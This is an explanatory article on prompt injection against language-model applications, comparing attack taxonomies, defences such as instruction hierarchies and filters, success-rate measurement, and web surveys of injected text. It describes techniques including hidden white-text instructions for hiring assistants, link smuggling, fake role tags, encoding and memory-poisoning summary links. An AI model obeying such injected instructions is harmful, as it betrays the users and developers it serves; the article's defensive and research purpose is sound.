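# The Parts of a Prompt Injection Attack: Intent, Framing, Filter Evasion and Add-ons, and How They Combine

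## Prompt injection and the systems it targets

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that reads text and writes a continuation of it. The attacker puts text where the model will read it, and the model acts on that text against the instructions of the application or user it serves. The term dates from 2022. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of these attacks, sorts them by how attackers construct their text, in a taxonomy called PIAtlas. The survey reports that OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, has put prompt injection at the top of its list for language-model applications in every edition since 2023. It also reports that OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have both said publicly that developers can contain the problem but not solve it.

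### What the model reads

The model behind a shop's chat window receives more than the question and reply that the customer sees. It first receives the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company that built the application, such as "stay polite", "discuss only our products" and "never promise a refund". It then receives the user's message, followed by any data the task requires, such as a web page, an email, an uploaded file or the result of a tool. A tool is any program the model can call, such as a web search or a calendar. The application runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, and a long task may repeat this loop many times. A system that chooses its own steps and acts through tools in this way is an agent.

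Damianakis and Psounis write the whole input, or context, as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is the segments of data. The model should follow the instructions in s and u, and treat d only as material to work on.

All of this reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments in which it processes text. Role tags mark which parts came from the system, the user or a tool. Older technologies also mixed commands with data, and engineers fixed the problem. Telephone networks once carried voices and switching commands on one channel, so a caller could control the switch by whistling. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how a new signalling standard moved the commands to a separate channel in the 1980s, so whistling no longer worked. Databases were vulnerable to SQL injection, in which text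 typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the typed text as a command.

Language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in the centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database handles commands and stored values by different mechanisms, so a programmer can keep them apart. A language model has a single mechanism, which predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, whether they come from a web page or the system prompt. Training can make the model give the two sources different weight, but it doesn't enforce a separation between them.

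Researchers can measure how well training teaches a model to separate instructions from data. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a test built on 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. The experimenters insert an unrelated instruction into either the instruction or the data and compare the outputs. A model scores well if it follows the extra instruction when it appears in the instruction part and ignores it when it appears in the data.

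*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers the most direct evidence of why role tags fail to prevent prompt injection. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which tag surrounded a passage. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening that included some of the model's own reasoning. The reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as user text. The model's internal representation depended much more on how the text sounded than on how it was tagged.

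That case study covers one conversation and one small open model, though the researchers found the same pattern in others. More importantly, across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose with the confusion about roles that the classifier measured, from 2% at the lowest level to 70% at the highest.

### Whose instructions should count

Model makers intend their models to rank sources. Damianakis and Psounis summarise several vendors' documents in the tiers below. They caution that the tiers are a summary, not a standard, and that vendors differ on some rows.

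| Authority | Source of the text |
|---|---|
| Absolute | The model maker's hard rules and safety training |
| Full | The platform's or provider's system prompt |
| High | The application developer's prompt; most descriptions of tools |
| Medium | The user's message and personal settings |
| Low or none, depending on the vendor | The model's own earlier replies and working notes |
| None | Tool results, retrieved documents, web pages, uploaded files, messages from sub-agents, automatically saved memories, text quoted inside a user's message |

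The top of the ranking is simpler than the bottom. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, separates hard rules, which developers and users can't override, from defaults, which they can. For example, a hard rule forbids helping a user make a bomb, but a user who asks to be roasted overrides a default against abuse and should get the roast.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, turns the ranking into a procedure. The procedure starts with the set of all possible replies, B₀, and goes through the roles in order (system, developer, user, tool). Cᵢ is the set of replies that role i's instructions allow. If some replies satisfy both the new instructions and everything accepted so far, the procedure keeps only those, so Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ. If no replies satisfy both, it skips the new instructions, so Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁. For example, if the system message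 forbids revealing a PIN, the model ignores a user's request for the PIN because no reply could satisfy both, but it follows a request to include the word "kiwi" because that conflicts with nothing.

Read literally, this procedure gives tool results a low rank, whereas the table gives them none. The difference matters when instructions are compatible. For example, a web page might contain an instruction to include a recipe in any summary of it. A summary with a recipe satisfies both the user's request and the page's instruction, so a model that follows every compatible instruction would include the recipe. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels, with data and tool outputs at the bottom, and likewise has the model follow instructions from any two levels if they are compatible. OpenAI's *Model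 Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, is stricter. It gives tool results and quoted text no authority by default and treats any instructions in them as information.

Even the strict version needs exceptions, because data often contains instructions that the user wants followed. A programmer who asks a coding assistant for a new feature expects it to follow the instructions in the project's README file. OpenAI therefore lets higher-ranking instructions delegate authority. In one example, a shop's developer pastes in a customer's preferences and tells the model to use them for style only. The preferences include a thank-you at the end of each reply and approval of any shipping discount the customer requests. The model should say thank you but refuse the discount. To decide this, the model must judge what the developer meant, and an attacker can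 try to exploit that judgement.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) relies more openly on judgement. It lists Anthropic, operators (the businesses that build on Anthropic's model Claude) and users in roughly descending order of trust, but says this "is not a strict hierarchy", since users are entitled to certain things that operators cannot take away. It agrees with OpenAI on how to treat instructions found in data. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account but not follow them directly.

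### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In a direct injection, the attacker types instructions to the model. OpenAI gives the example of an AI maths tutor whose developer has told it to give hints but never the full solution. A pupil tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The pupil is both user and attacker, and any harm falls on the developer.

In an indirect injection, the attacker puts text in a web page, an email or a file that a model later reads, and never interacts with the application directly. The user is usually the victim and may never see the injected text. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists among its mildest cases web pages with a hidden request to include a recipe for flan. A visitor who asks an assistant to summarise such a page may get the recipe along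 with the summary.

A jailbreak instead aims to make the model produce something it was trained to refuse for safety reasons, whether or not an application is involved. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) uses the mild running example of a question about which tools would cut down a stop sign. The models tested refused the plain question, and a jailbreak is a reworded version that gets an answer. If someone sends that version to a model with no system prompt, there are no application instructions to override, so it is not an injection by Damianakis and Psounis's definition. The maths pupil's message is an injection but not a jailbreak, because no safety rule forbids solving for the sides of a rectangle. A single message can also be both an injection and a jailbreak.

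People in the field use these terms more loosely. Unit 42 uses "jailbreak methods" to mean ways of wording an indirect injection. Ye and colleagues count a chat jailbreak as a prompt injection only when it imitates a more privileged role.

### Four places to stop an attack

In David C's example of an indirect injection, a recruiter's application uses a model to score CVs, and one CV contains hidden instructions to approve the candidate. The application's builders might stop the attack at any of four points.

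An input filter checks the CV before the model reads it. The simplest kind blocks known phrases, but David C warns against relying on it because an attacker can rephrase an attack endlessly. More complex filters are trained models that classify text as suspicious or safe.

The model's own training comes next. *IHEval* (2025), a benchmark for following the ranking, found that stating it explicitly in the prompt brought no noticeable improvement. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), which first proposed the ranking, found that training on examples of it worked far better than stating it in the system message. But a model can learn from such training to refuse whenever it sees the word "password", which earns full marks on many security exercises and makes it useless to an honest customer. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues included tasks in which the password was not secret and refusal counted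 as failure. A second model wrote conflicting messages and revised them as the first model improved, and short programs graded the replies. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Developers can also help a trained model by clearly marking data as data, for instance by enclosing it in tags.

An output filter inspects the reply before the user or another program receives it. It can catch a leaked password or a dangerous recipe however well the attacker disguised the request. In the recruiter's case it would probably catch nothing, because an approval produced by an injection looks exactly like a legitimate one.

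The last defence is to limit what the model can do, and David C stresses this one most. He compares the model to a confused deputy, the security term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for them. Designers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so they should assume it will sometimes fail and use conventional code to restrict what it can then do. He passes on a rule of thumb that a model reading text from some party should have only that party's privileges. A model that reads strangers' emails would then have no access to sensitive tools. OpenAI adds that an assistant should agree on a scope with the user and ask before taking consequential or irreversible steps. The recruiter could let the model sort CVs and leave invitations to a person.

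Filters and action limits are guardrails, meaning checks outside the model. Training works inside it, and so depends on what the model has learned.

### Two ways that safety training fails

Wei and colleagues proposed two general reasons why safety-trained models still give in to jailbreaks, and later work still uses both.

Some attacks exploit competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe. These aims usually agree, but an attacker looks for a request on which they conflict, so that refusing would go against what the model has learned about being helpful. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives the everyday example of a request presented as being for research or education.

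The second is mismatched generalisation, a gap in what safety training covers. A model learns to read from a large and varied body of text, but its safety training uses a much smaller one. The model can therefore understand requests in some forms, such as unusual encodings, that it was never trained to refuse, and it answers them as if it had no safety training.

Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models would fix either problem. Size doesn't remove a conflict between training goals, and a more capable model can process more kinds of text, which can widen the gap in coverage unless safety training expands to cover them. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. The new attacks they built from the two ideas are decent evidence for them, though that evidence concerns 2023 models and jailbreaks rather than injection.

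The second idea, mismatched generalisation, does seem to carry over to prompt injection. Ye and colleagues distinguish a model that resists an injected command because it recognises the text as tool output from one that resists because it has seen similar attacks in training. The latter will fail on an unfamiliar attack.

### Counting success

Studies of these attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the stated goal. The rate means little without the study's definitions of an attempt and a success.

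Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer to the forbidden question as a successful attack, without scoring its quality or accuracy. In their agent experiment, Ye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent actually uploaded the private file to an outside server. Guo and colleagues report the reverse, the share of cases in which the model kept to the higher-priority rule, so a higher number is better. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) lists other definitions of success in use, from a breach of policy to useful help with the harmful task, and notes that the right one depends on the harm. An abusive message does harm as soon as the model writes it, whereas instructions for a harmful activity may have to be correct before they help anyone.

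Repeated attempts can change the reported success rate even more. Some studies count every answer separately, while others count a request as a success if any of several tries works. If each independent try has a 10% chance of working, the first method gives a rate of 10%, and the second gives about 65% with ten tries per request (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65).

The judge is another source of error. Most studies need a person or a model to decide whether each answer counts as a success, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that judges make more errors on some attacks than on others. Attacks that add strings of nonsense characters may produce more confused answers, which common automated judges sometimes mistake for compliance. This can make the attacks look stronger than they are. Success rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the goal, the number of tries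 and the judging were similar, which they often were not.

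## Dividing an attack into intent, framing, evasion and add-ons

Researchers who want to compare attacks also need a common way to describe them. Two testers may both report that "encoding" got past a chatbot's filter, even though one encoded the request and the other asked for an encoded answer. Many companies and research groups have published schemes for sorting these attacks. Damianakis and Psounis collected 44 of these schemes and found no two that divide the wording of attacks the same way.

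The division into intent, framing, evasion and add-ons comes from Jason Haddix, a penetration tester (someone companies pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses). He founded the security firm Arcanum and has spent about three years testing companies' live AI systems, according to Conference Intel's *Attacking AI* (2026), a review of one of his talks.

### Haddix's scheme and its history

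In his talks, Haddix sorts the ingredients of a prompt injection into intents, techniques, evasions and utilities. A daily.dev summary of one talk describes the scheme as inspired by Metasploit, a widely used tool for attacking conventional software. A Metasploit tester picks an exploit to break into the target and a payload, the code to run once inside, and can add an encoder to disguise the payload. Because these parts are modular, the same payload can work with many exploits.

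In Haddix's version, the intent is what the attacker wants, the technique is how the attacker manipulates the model, and the evasion is how the attacker gets the text past filters. Techniques include most kinds of framing, such as a made-up role or a claim of authority. But the term is broader than framing, since his list of techniques also includes a bare request with no framing.

Utilities are harder to define. Video Highlight's *Hacking AI is TOO EASY (this should be illegal)*, an automated summary of a video interview with Haddix, gives one clear example, a rewriting aid that replaces the words of an image request with synonyms and metaphors so that the image generator's filter doesn't recognise it. The interview also covers link smuggling, which sends private data out of the system inside a web link to the attacker's server. Both help an attack without being its goal, which is roughly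 what "add-on" means.

The published taxonomy also has four parts, but not the same four. Executive Offense's *The Arcanum Prompt Injection Taxonomy v1.5*, a post in Haddix's newsletter, lists intents, techniques, evasions and inputs. Inputs are the places where an attack can enter a system, so they correspond to placement, not utilities. Executive Offense's *The Arcanum Prompt Injection Taxonomy 1.6.1*, which announced the June 2026 version, keeps these four parts.

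Items that might have counted as utilities are now spread across the other parts. Damianakis and Psounis's breakdown of version 1.6.1 lists link smuggling as an evasion and demands about the form of the answer, such as a ban on refusing, as techniques.

Version 1.6.1 also grew from 107 entries to 172. Haddix added 41 techniques, 12 evasions and 9 intents, on the view that most of the activity has moved beyond single messages telling a model to ignore its instructions. Many of the new techniques involve long conversations, agents with tools, or models that write out their reasoning before they answer. One covers a tool that works normally at first and turns malicious later.

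Each entry now has a permanent code, so a tester can cite "PIT-T-29" in a report and the client can look it up. Most entries also list the equivalent names from other frameworks, including OWASP's list, lists from the US standards agency NIST, and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

### Separating the goal from the method

Several other schemes mainly separate what an attacker wants from how the attack works. *Introducing a Taxonomy of Adversarial Prompt Engineering* (Parker, Simpson and Lu, 2025), from the AI security company HiddenLayer, adapts the hierarchy of tactics, techniques and procedures from military doctrine. It replaces procedures with prompts, the text that someone sends. A technique is a pattern that recurs across prompts, such as forbidding the model to use words of refusal. A tactic is a group of similar techniques. For instance, the tactic "context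 manipulation" includes faked tool results and faked conversations.

Parker and colleagues put objectives outside this ladder. An analyst can see which techniques a prompt uses but can usually only infer what its author wanted. MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of conventional attack methods, differs in that its tactics are often goals, such as gaining access or getting data out. Lu (2026) argues in *Updating HiddenLayer’s APE Taxonomy* that ATT&CK's approach doesn't suit prompts, because the same wording can serve many goals.

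HiddenLayer's first list of objectives mixed goals with methods. One of its nine entries was evading input or output filters, which, as Lu points out, is usually a step toward another goal. Lu rebuilt the list around the three traditional concerns of computer security: confidentiality, integrity and availability. An exposed password is a failure of confidentiality, a manipulated decision is a failure of integrity, and a bill inflated by pointless requests falls under availability.

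Lu also removed or demoted several techniques in the same revision, including one that overlapped too much with ordinary prompting. Haddix's list was growing at about the same time. The number of entries in a taxonomy therefore depends partly on how finely its author divides the techniques, and is a poor measure of how many kinds of attack exist.

*A Standardization Guide to Prompt Injection* (Saban, 2026) divides an attack into only two parts, intent and technique. Saban, who works at the security company Lasso, defines a technique as a deliberate change to a prompt that makes the intended outcome more likely, and notes that the same technique can serve an innocent purpose. The guide sorts techniques into nine groups, but it doesn't separate framing, such as role-play and emotional pressure, from filter evasion, such as encoding an instruction or splitting it into pieces.

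Unit 42 divides the attacks it finds on web pages by attacker intent, prompt delivery and jailbreak method. Prompt delivery is how the attacker hides the text in the page, for example in tiny letters or in the same colour as the background. Jailbreak methods include both persuasion and encoding. Saban, by contrast, counts a jailbreak as an intent.

CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, has the longest list. It counts over 200 techniques, up from the 185 or more in its *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods*. The new entries have codes beginning with PT or IM. The PT entries mostly describe features of the text, such as a rule that does nothing until a trigger phrase appears. The one new IM entry describes how the text arrives. A user unknowingly pastes a note with hidden instructions into a customer database, and an assistant reads it later. CrowdStrike adds that a single incident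 can involve several entries, so defenders learn little from the label "prompt injection" alone.

### PIAtlas's six classes

Damianakis and Psounis limit PIAtlas to construction, the way the attacker builds the text around the request. They leave out the attacker's goals, how the text reaches the model, and how the attacker came up with the text, whether by hand or with an automated search.

The classification starts from the question of what else in the text an attacker can change, if the request stays fixed, to make a model comply. It was not built from a list of known attacks. It describes a model as making six decisions about any instruction it finds. The model must read the text, work out who it comes from, rank it against its existing instructions, weigh any reasons given for obeying, consider whether the request suits the situation, and choose a form for its answer. This is a simplified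 account of behaviour and makes no claim about how the model works internally. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and each of those parts defines one class.

The examples below describe attacks from public test sets. The last column shows approximately how each class fits the four-part scheme.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Example | Nearest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | The text cancels earlier instructions and adds a new one | No close match |
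| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | The text imitates the end of the assistant's own answer | Framing |
| Obfuscation | How legible the text is to a check | The request is in a simple cipher | Filter evasion |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | The writer claims to be the reader's boss | Framing |
| Scenario framing | The situation | The request takes place on a planet where sharing personal data is normal | Framing |
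| Output coercion | The form of the response | The reply must consist of two set sentences | Add-on |

The classes divide further into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. An attack can belong to several classes, depending on what its text contains, and nearly every attack belongs to the first, because every injection contains an instruction. OpenAI's Model Spec gives the scheme some outside support. Damianakis and Psounis read it as guiding models through five of the six decisions, all except legibility.

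Written rules settle borderline cases according to which part of the text has changed. Social engineering includes claiming authority in ordinary prose, claiming to hold a role, and arguing that the model shouldn't refuse. Claiming authority with a fake system tag is structural spoofing, giving the model a role is scenario framing, and simply forbidding the model to refuse is output coercion.

Damianakis and Psounis concede that there could be fewer than six classes, since merging social engineering with scenario framing would still make sense, but this would lose the distinction between giving a reason to comply and changing the situation. They would add a class only for attacks that work through a part of the text no existing class covers, that no existing class could absorb as a technique, that recur in at least three independent public sources, and that call for a different kind of defence.

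Their main test of whether six classes were enough was a comparison with the 44 earlier schemes, which date from 2022 to September 2026 and contain 1,488 categories. Damianakis and Psounis matched 779 of these categories to at least one of their classes and judged that the other 709 describe something else, such as goals or routes into the system, so none needed a seventh class.

This is reasonable evidence that the classes are broad enough, but it isn't a strict test. The same two people designed the classes and did the matching, and they describe some of the matches as "closest" fits. They also placed nearly half of the categories outside the scheme, where a missing class could be hard to notice.

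Only 8 of the 29 other schemes that Damianakis and Psounis compared in most detail have a category for structural spoofing. MITRE ATLAS has one, but NIST and OWASP do not.

### One hidden sentence on a web page

Suppose a designer applies for a job and links to an online portfolio. The page includes an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI hiring assistant to rate the designer highly. The recruiter can't see the instruction, but the assistant receives it with the rest of the text. The case is realistic, since one study of injections on live web pages, included in Damianakis and Psounis's comparison, has categories for promoting a job candidate and for targeting assistants that screen applicants.

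The schemes agree fairly well about the designer's aim and much less about the rest.

| Scheme | The high rating | The web page | The white letters | The wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haddix, version 1.6.1 | Intent | Input | No clear place | Technique |
| Unit 42 | Attacker intent | No separate part | Prompt delivery | Jailbreak method, if any |
| HiddenLayer | Objective (integrity) | No separate layer | No separate layer | Technique, if any |
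| Lasso | Intent | Technique | Technique | Technique |
| PIAtlas | Goal, left out | Delivery, left out | Delivery, left out | Instruction manipulation |

The white letters are the hardest part to classify. Haddix defines evasions as ways past filters, but white letters hide the sentence from a person, and a filter that reads the page's text would still receive it in full. Saban counts hidden text in a web page as a technique called instruction smuggling. Damianakis and Psounis don't count white letters as obfuscation, because the model receives ordinary text whatever its colour. They would count invisible characters that reach the model.

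The designer's sentence is worded so plainly that HiddenLayer's scheme may have nothing to record. Parker and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious prompt may use no special technique. PIAtlas does have a label for a plain command, but nearly every attack receives it. The designer's trick works mostly because of where the sentence is and how the page hides it, and PIAtlas classifies neither. Damianakis and Psounis examined 13 real incidents and found that in many of them, too, the clever part was the delivery.

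"Delivery" is the word most likely to mislead someone comparing these schemes. Haddix uses it for the difference between direct and indirect injection. Unit 42 uses it for the way a page conceals the injected text. Damianakis and Psounis use it much more broadly, to cover both of these as well as the type of file, the use of images or sound, and the spread of an attack over several messages.

Saban uses "delivery" in yet another sense, calling translation a "delivery mechanism" because a model asked to translate a harmful passage may treat it as text to work on rather than a request to refuse. Damianakis and Psounis count a request to translate as part of the instruction, so it belongs to construction, not delivery. A statistic about "delivery methods" is therefore hard to interpret without its author's definition. "Placement" is a clearer word for where the text enters the system.

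### Whether the parts are independent

A modular scheme is most useful if a tester can change one part without changing the others. Damianakis and Psounis checked this for their own classes. They took a request for an email assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address and rewrote it for each class, changing one part of the text at a time. They also argue that any two versions differ by a choice the attacker makes separately.

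Goal and framing are just as clearly separate in the cases Lu calls pretexting, where the attacker keeps the request and changes the story around it.

An attacker can vary the parts separately when writing, but their effects may still depend on each other. A fictional setting might help one request succeed and make the model more likely to refuse another. Finding out would require experiments that vary one part at a time and measure the success rate.

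Some parts also overlap. Filter evasion always acts on other words in the attack, so Damianakis and Psounis allow only obfuscation to share a stretch of text with another class. For example, a claim of authority written in a foreign language is both social engineering and obfuscation.

Add-ons are the hardest part to separate from the others. Haddix's rewriting aid is a utility, but it is meant to get past a filter, which is how he defines an evasion. Link smuggling looks like an add-on because it takes data out of the system, but it also disguises the data from filters. It is useful only if the attacker wants data, so the choice of intent limits which add-ons are worth using. The designer, for example, wants a good rating and has no use for the recruiter's files.

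Despite these overlaps, the four parts work well as questions to ask about an attack: what its author wants, why the model might accept it, what hides it from a check, and what else helps it along. They work less well as separate categories, because one phrase can fit two of them.

### Whether two people would label an attack alike

The best evidence on consistent labelling comes from Damianakis and Psounis, who had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 label 8,663 attack texts. The model was given the definitions and boundary rules, selected every class and technique that applied, and quoted the words that supported each label. Over 99.5% of the quotations matched the text exactly.

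Damianakis, the first author, then labelled 300 of the texts without seeing the model's labels or where the texts came from. The table compares the two sets of labels. Both missing and extra labels lower the overall score, micro-F1, and a perfect match scores 1.

| | Six classes | 34 techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, model against human | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Texts with exactly the same set of labels | 87% | 56% |
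| Overall score, model against itself (64 texts) | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The class figures are strong, even without the class found in nearly every text, which both labellers could assign almost automatically. Judging by the published counts, leaving that class out lowers the overall score only to about 0.96. The researchers had also picked four hard boundaries between classes in advance, such as real urgency versus mere emphasis. Across all four, the model and Damianakis put only two texts on opposite sides of a boundary.

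The technique labels are less reliable. The model and Damianakis chose exactly the same set of techniques for only slightly more than half of the texts, so a statistic about a single technique could be quite inaccurate. The model also somewhat overcounted obfuscation, labeling it in 110 of the 300 texts, while Damianakis labeled it in 100.

The larger problem is that the only human labeller had helped write the rules. The figures show that a model can apply those rules much as one of their authors does, but not that two people who had no part in writing them would agree, which Damianakis and Psounis say they didn't measure. The announcements from Haddix, HiddenLayer, Lasso and CrowdStrike give no agreement figures. Saban's guide places reverse psychology in two groups, depending on how the attacker uses it.

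Intent would probably be harder to label than construction, for the reason Parker and colleagues gave. The text alone can't show whether the hidden sentence in the portfolio is an attempt to get a job, a joke, or a test to see if the recruiter uses AI.

Damianakis and Psounis also tested, without human judgement of individual texts, whether attacks built in the same way would be grouped together. They used a separate language model to turn 4,663 attack texts into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts the model treats as similar, and a program then grouped the texts by those numbers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the labels, the grouping scored 0.36. The score rose to 0.51 when they told the model to represent a text's rhetorical strategy and ignore its topic.

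That result is only weak evidence that the classes are natural kinds of attack that anyone would discover. Sorting the attacks by the test set they came from scores 0.40, because each test set reuses its own templates. When two attacks from different test sets had identical technique labels, the program put them in the same group only 0.2% of the time, compared with 4.8% for random pairs. It was evidently grouping attacks by each test set's writing style as well as its methods.

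### What 9.9 trillion combinations would mean

In a modular scheme, multiplying the number of options for each part gives the number of possible combinations. According to Video Highlight's summary, Haddix said attackers can choose from 9.9 trillion combinations, but the summary doesn't include a calculation.

Picking one entry from each of four lists can't produce a number that large, even with the 172 entries of version 1.6.1. Four equal lists of 43 entries would give the most combinations, about 3.4 million (43⁴). The total rises much faster if an attacker can use several entries from the same list. If an attack can have or lack each of 43 features, there are 2⁴³ combinations, or about 8.8 trillion. A total in the trillions is therefore easy to reach and depends mainly on the rules for counting.

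The figure does support David C's warning against relying on filters that block known phrases. Damianakis and Psounis similarly point out that a text of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10²⁵⁰ forms, too many for any tester to try. They conclude that testers should look for structure in attacks. Public test sets suggest that such structure exists, since a typical template in them uses only two of the six classes.

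The number of combinations doesn't show how many of them work. Many would be pointless, like a data-smuggling link in the designer's portfolio, and others would be trivial variants. Even the attacks that people try mostly fail. In two public competitions that recorded the results, 4,381 of 196,196 distinct submissions (2.2%) reached their goal.

One defence can stop many combinations. For example, if an application can't send data to outside addresses, every attack that relies on link smuggling fails.

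## What attackers want, and how often

An attack's intent largely determines how much harm it could do. Several teams have searched the public web for injected text and sorted it by apparent purpose. Most of it is meant to disrupt AI systems or keep them away. Very little is meant to steal data, although data theft is a common goal in security tests.

### Six common aims

Some attackers want the system prompt. It may contain confidential business rules, and Unit 42 points out that knowing it helps an attacker write better attacks later.

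Other attackers want data the model can reach. Lu's revised list of objectives distinguishes a user's own data, another customer's data, passwords and keys, and documents the application retrieves.

An attacker who targets an agent may want it to take an action. Unit 42 found one web page with instructions to send $5,000 to a PayPal account and another with instructions to buy a pair of running shoes.

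A fourth aim is a favourable judgement, such as a high rating for a job candidate, a glowing review or approval of a scam advertisement. Ordinary businesses do this too. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different promotional prompts from 31 companies, including one that sold security products, in links that passed through email. Such a link, often behind a "Summarize with AI" button, opens the reader's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction to its memory, it may favour the company in later conversations.

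Disruption covers anything that makes the system useless, slow or expensive. One blog that Unit 42 found contains an instruction for AI readers to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, a collection from the security company Forcepoint, includes a page with a notice that the copyright owner forbids assistants to answer questions about the page, and that they should write a poem about corn instead.

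The sixth aim is prohibited content, the usual goal of a jailbreak. Applications differ in what they prohibit, so Lu's taxonomy labels the kind of content, such as phishing messages or extremist material, and leaves the operator to decide whether it breaks the rules.

### Severity depends on the system

Unit 42 sorts the aims it found on web pages into four levels of severity.

| Level | What the attacker is trying to do | Examples |
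|---|---|---|
| Low | Waste effort or spoil the output, without lasting harm | Irrelevant output, blocking scrapers, very long replies |
| Medium | Bias the output in matters that don't involve money | Hiring decisions, one-sided reviews, making an assistant refuse to read a page |
| High | Make money directly, or get harmful content past a check | Approval of scam advertisements, promotion of phishing sites, unauthorised payments |
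| Critical | Damage infrastructure, or expose private data or system instructions | Deleting databases, leaking contact lists or the system prompt, crashing the host computer |

Unit 42 ranks attacks by intent because defenders seldom see which attack texts have worked. Its severity levels therefore reflect what a successful attack would do, not how likely it is to succeed. A single line telling any AI reader to delete its database counts as critical, even if no system that reads the page has a database to delete. Some of the ratings are debatable. A leaked system prompt is rated critical, for example, but a prompt that says little more than "stay polite" hardly needs protecting.

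The same text can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. An assistant that can only summarise would, at worst, repeat the page's $5,000 payment instructions to the user, but an agent with access to the user's PayPal account could send the money. According to Sewani, the impact grows with the AI system's privileges. A severity rating is therefore meaningful only when it considers the attacker's aim and the system together.

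Practitioners seem to be giving more weight to these privileges. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP's 2026 list moved "excessive agency" from sixth place to third. The term means that a system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs.

### Three searches of the web

Unit 42's figures come from its telemetry, the data it collects as a security company. The most common aims were irrelevant output (28.6%), data destruction (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 also counted where the text was on the page. Visible plain text accounted for 37.8%, text inside the attributes of HTML tags for 19.8%, and text hidden by the page's styling for 16.9%. Most of the pages (75.8%) contained a single injected prompt. Unit 42 doesn't say how many pages it analyzed or how it selected them, so these percentages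 can't be used to estimate how common injection is.

Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe their method in much more detail in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injection, mostly variations on known patterns. Two reviewers then checked the matches, some of them in groups, and removed tutorials, news articles and other harmless uses.

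They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages in Common Crawl, or about eight pages in every million. They found more by searching directly for the phrases on Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. Because these results came from direct searches, they broaden the collection but don't help estimate how common injection is. The whole collection has 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. The table gives their apparent aims, with shares that add up to more than 100% because one text can have several aims.

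| Apparent aim | Injections | Share | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
| Keeping personal or copyrighted material from AI use | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
| Improving a reputation or ranking | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
| Stealing data or the system prompt | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

Many of these authors don't fit the usual picture of an attacker. In 78% of cases the text was part of the site operator's own content, and only 1.4% came from users, for example in comments. Text meant to detect AI visitors typically contains an instruction for any AI filling in a form to include a particular word, which exposes automated applications and accounts. Job candidates who promote themselves to hiring software, like the designer with the white letters, account for only 48 injections.

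These texts also tend to stay online. About two thirds of the pages for which the researchers found a copy from a year earlier already contained an injection at that time.

In April 2026, Google published its own search of Common Crawl. It looked for common phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and had people check the results. It found pranks, self-promotion, attempts to deter AI agents, and some instructions it considers helpful, such as a request to add context to a summary. One site had text meant to lure AI readers to a page that never stops loading. Google also found a few attempts to steal data or delete files, but most were simple and seemed to come from site owners running experiments or playing pranks.

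Google then repeated the search on several editions of the archive and found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no totals, so the rise could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. A change over three months is weak evidence of a trend. Google expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication, because AI systems are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can now automate more of their work.

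### Why the counts differ

The studies' figures differ most for destructive commands. Data destruction makes up 14.2% of Unit 42's cases, whereas the closest category in Khodayari and colleagues' collection, command injection, contains 157 texts, or 1%. This is probably partly because a security company's telemetry includes more malicious sites than a general web archive does.

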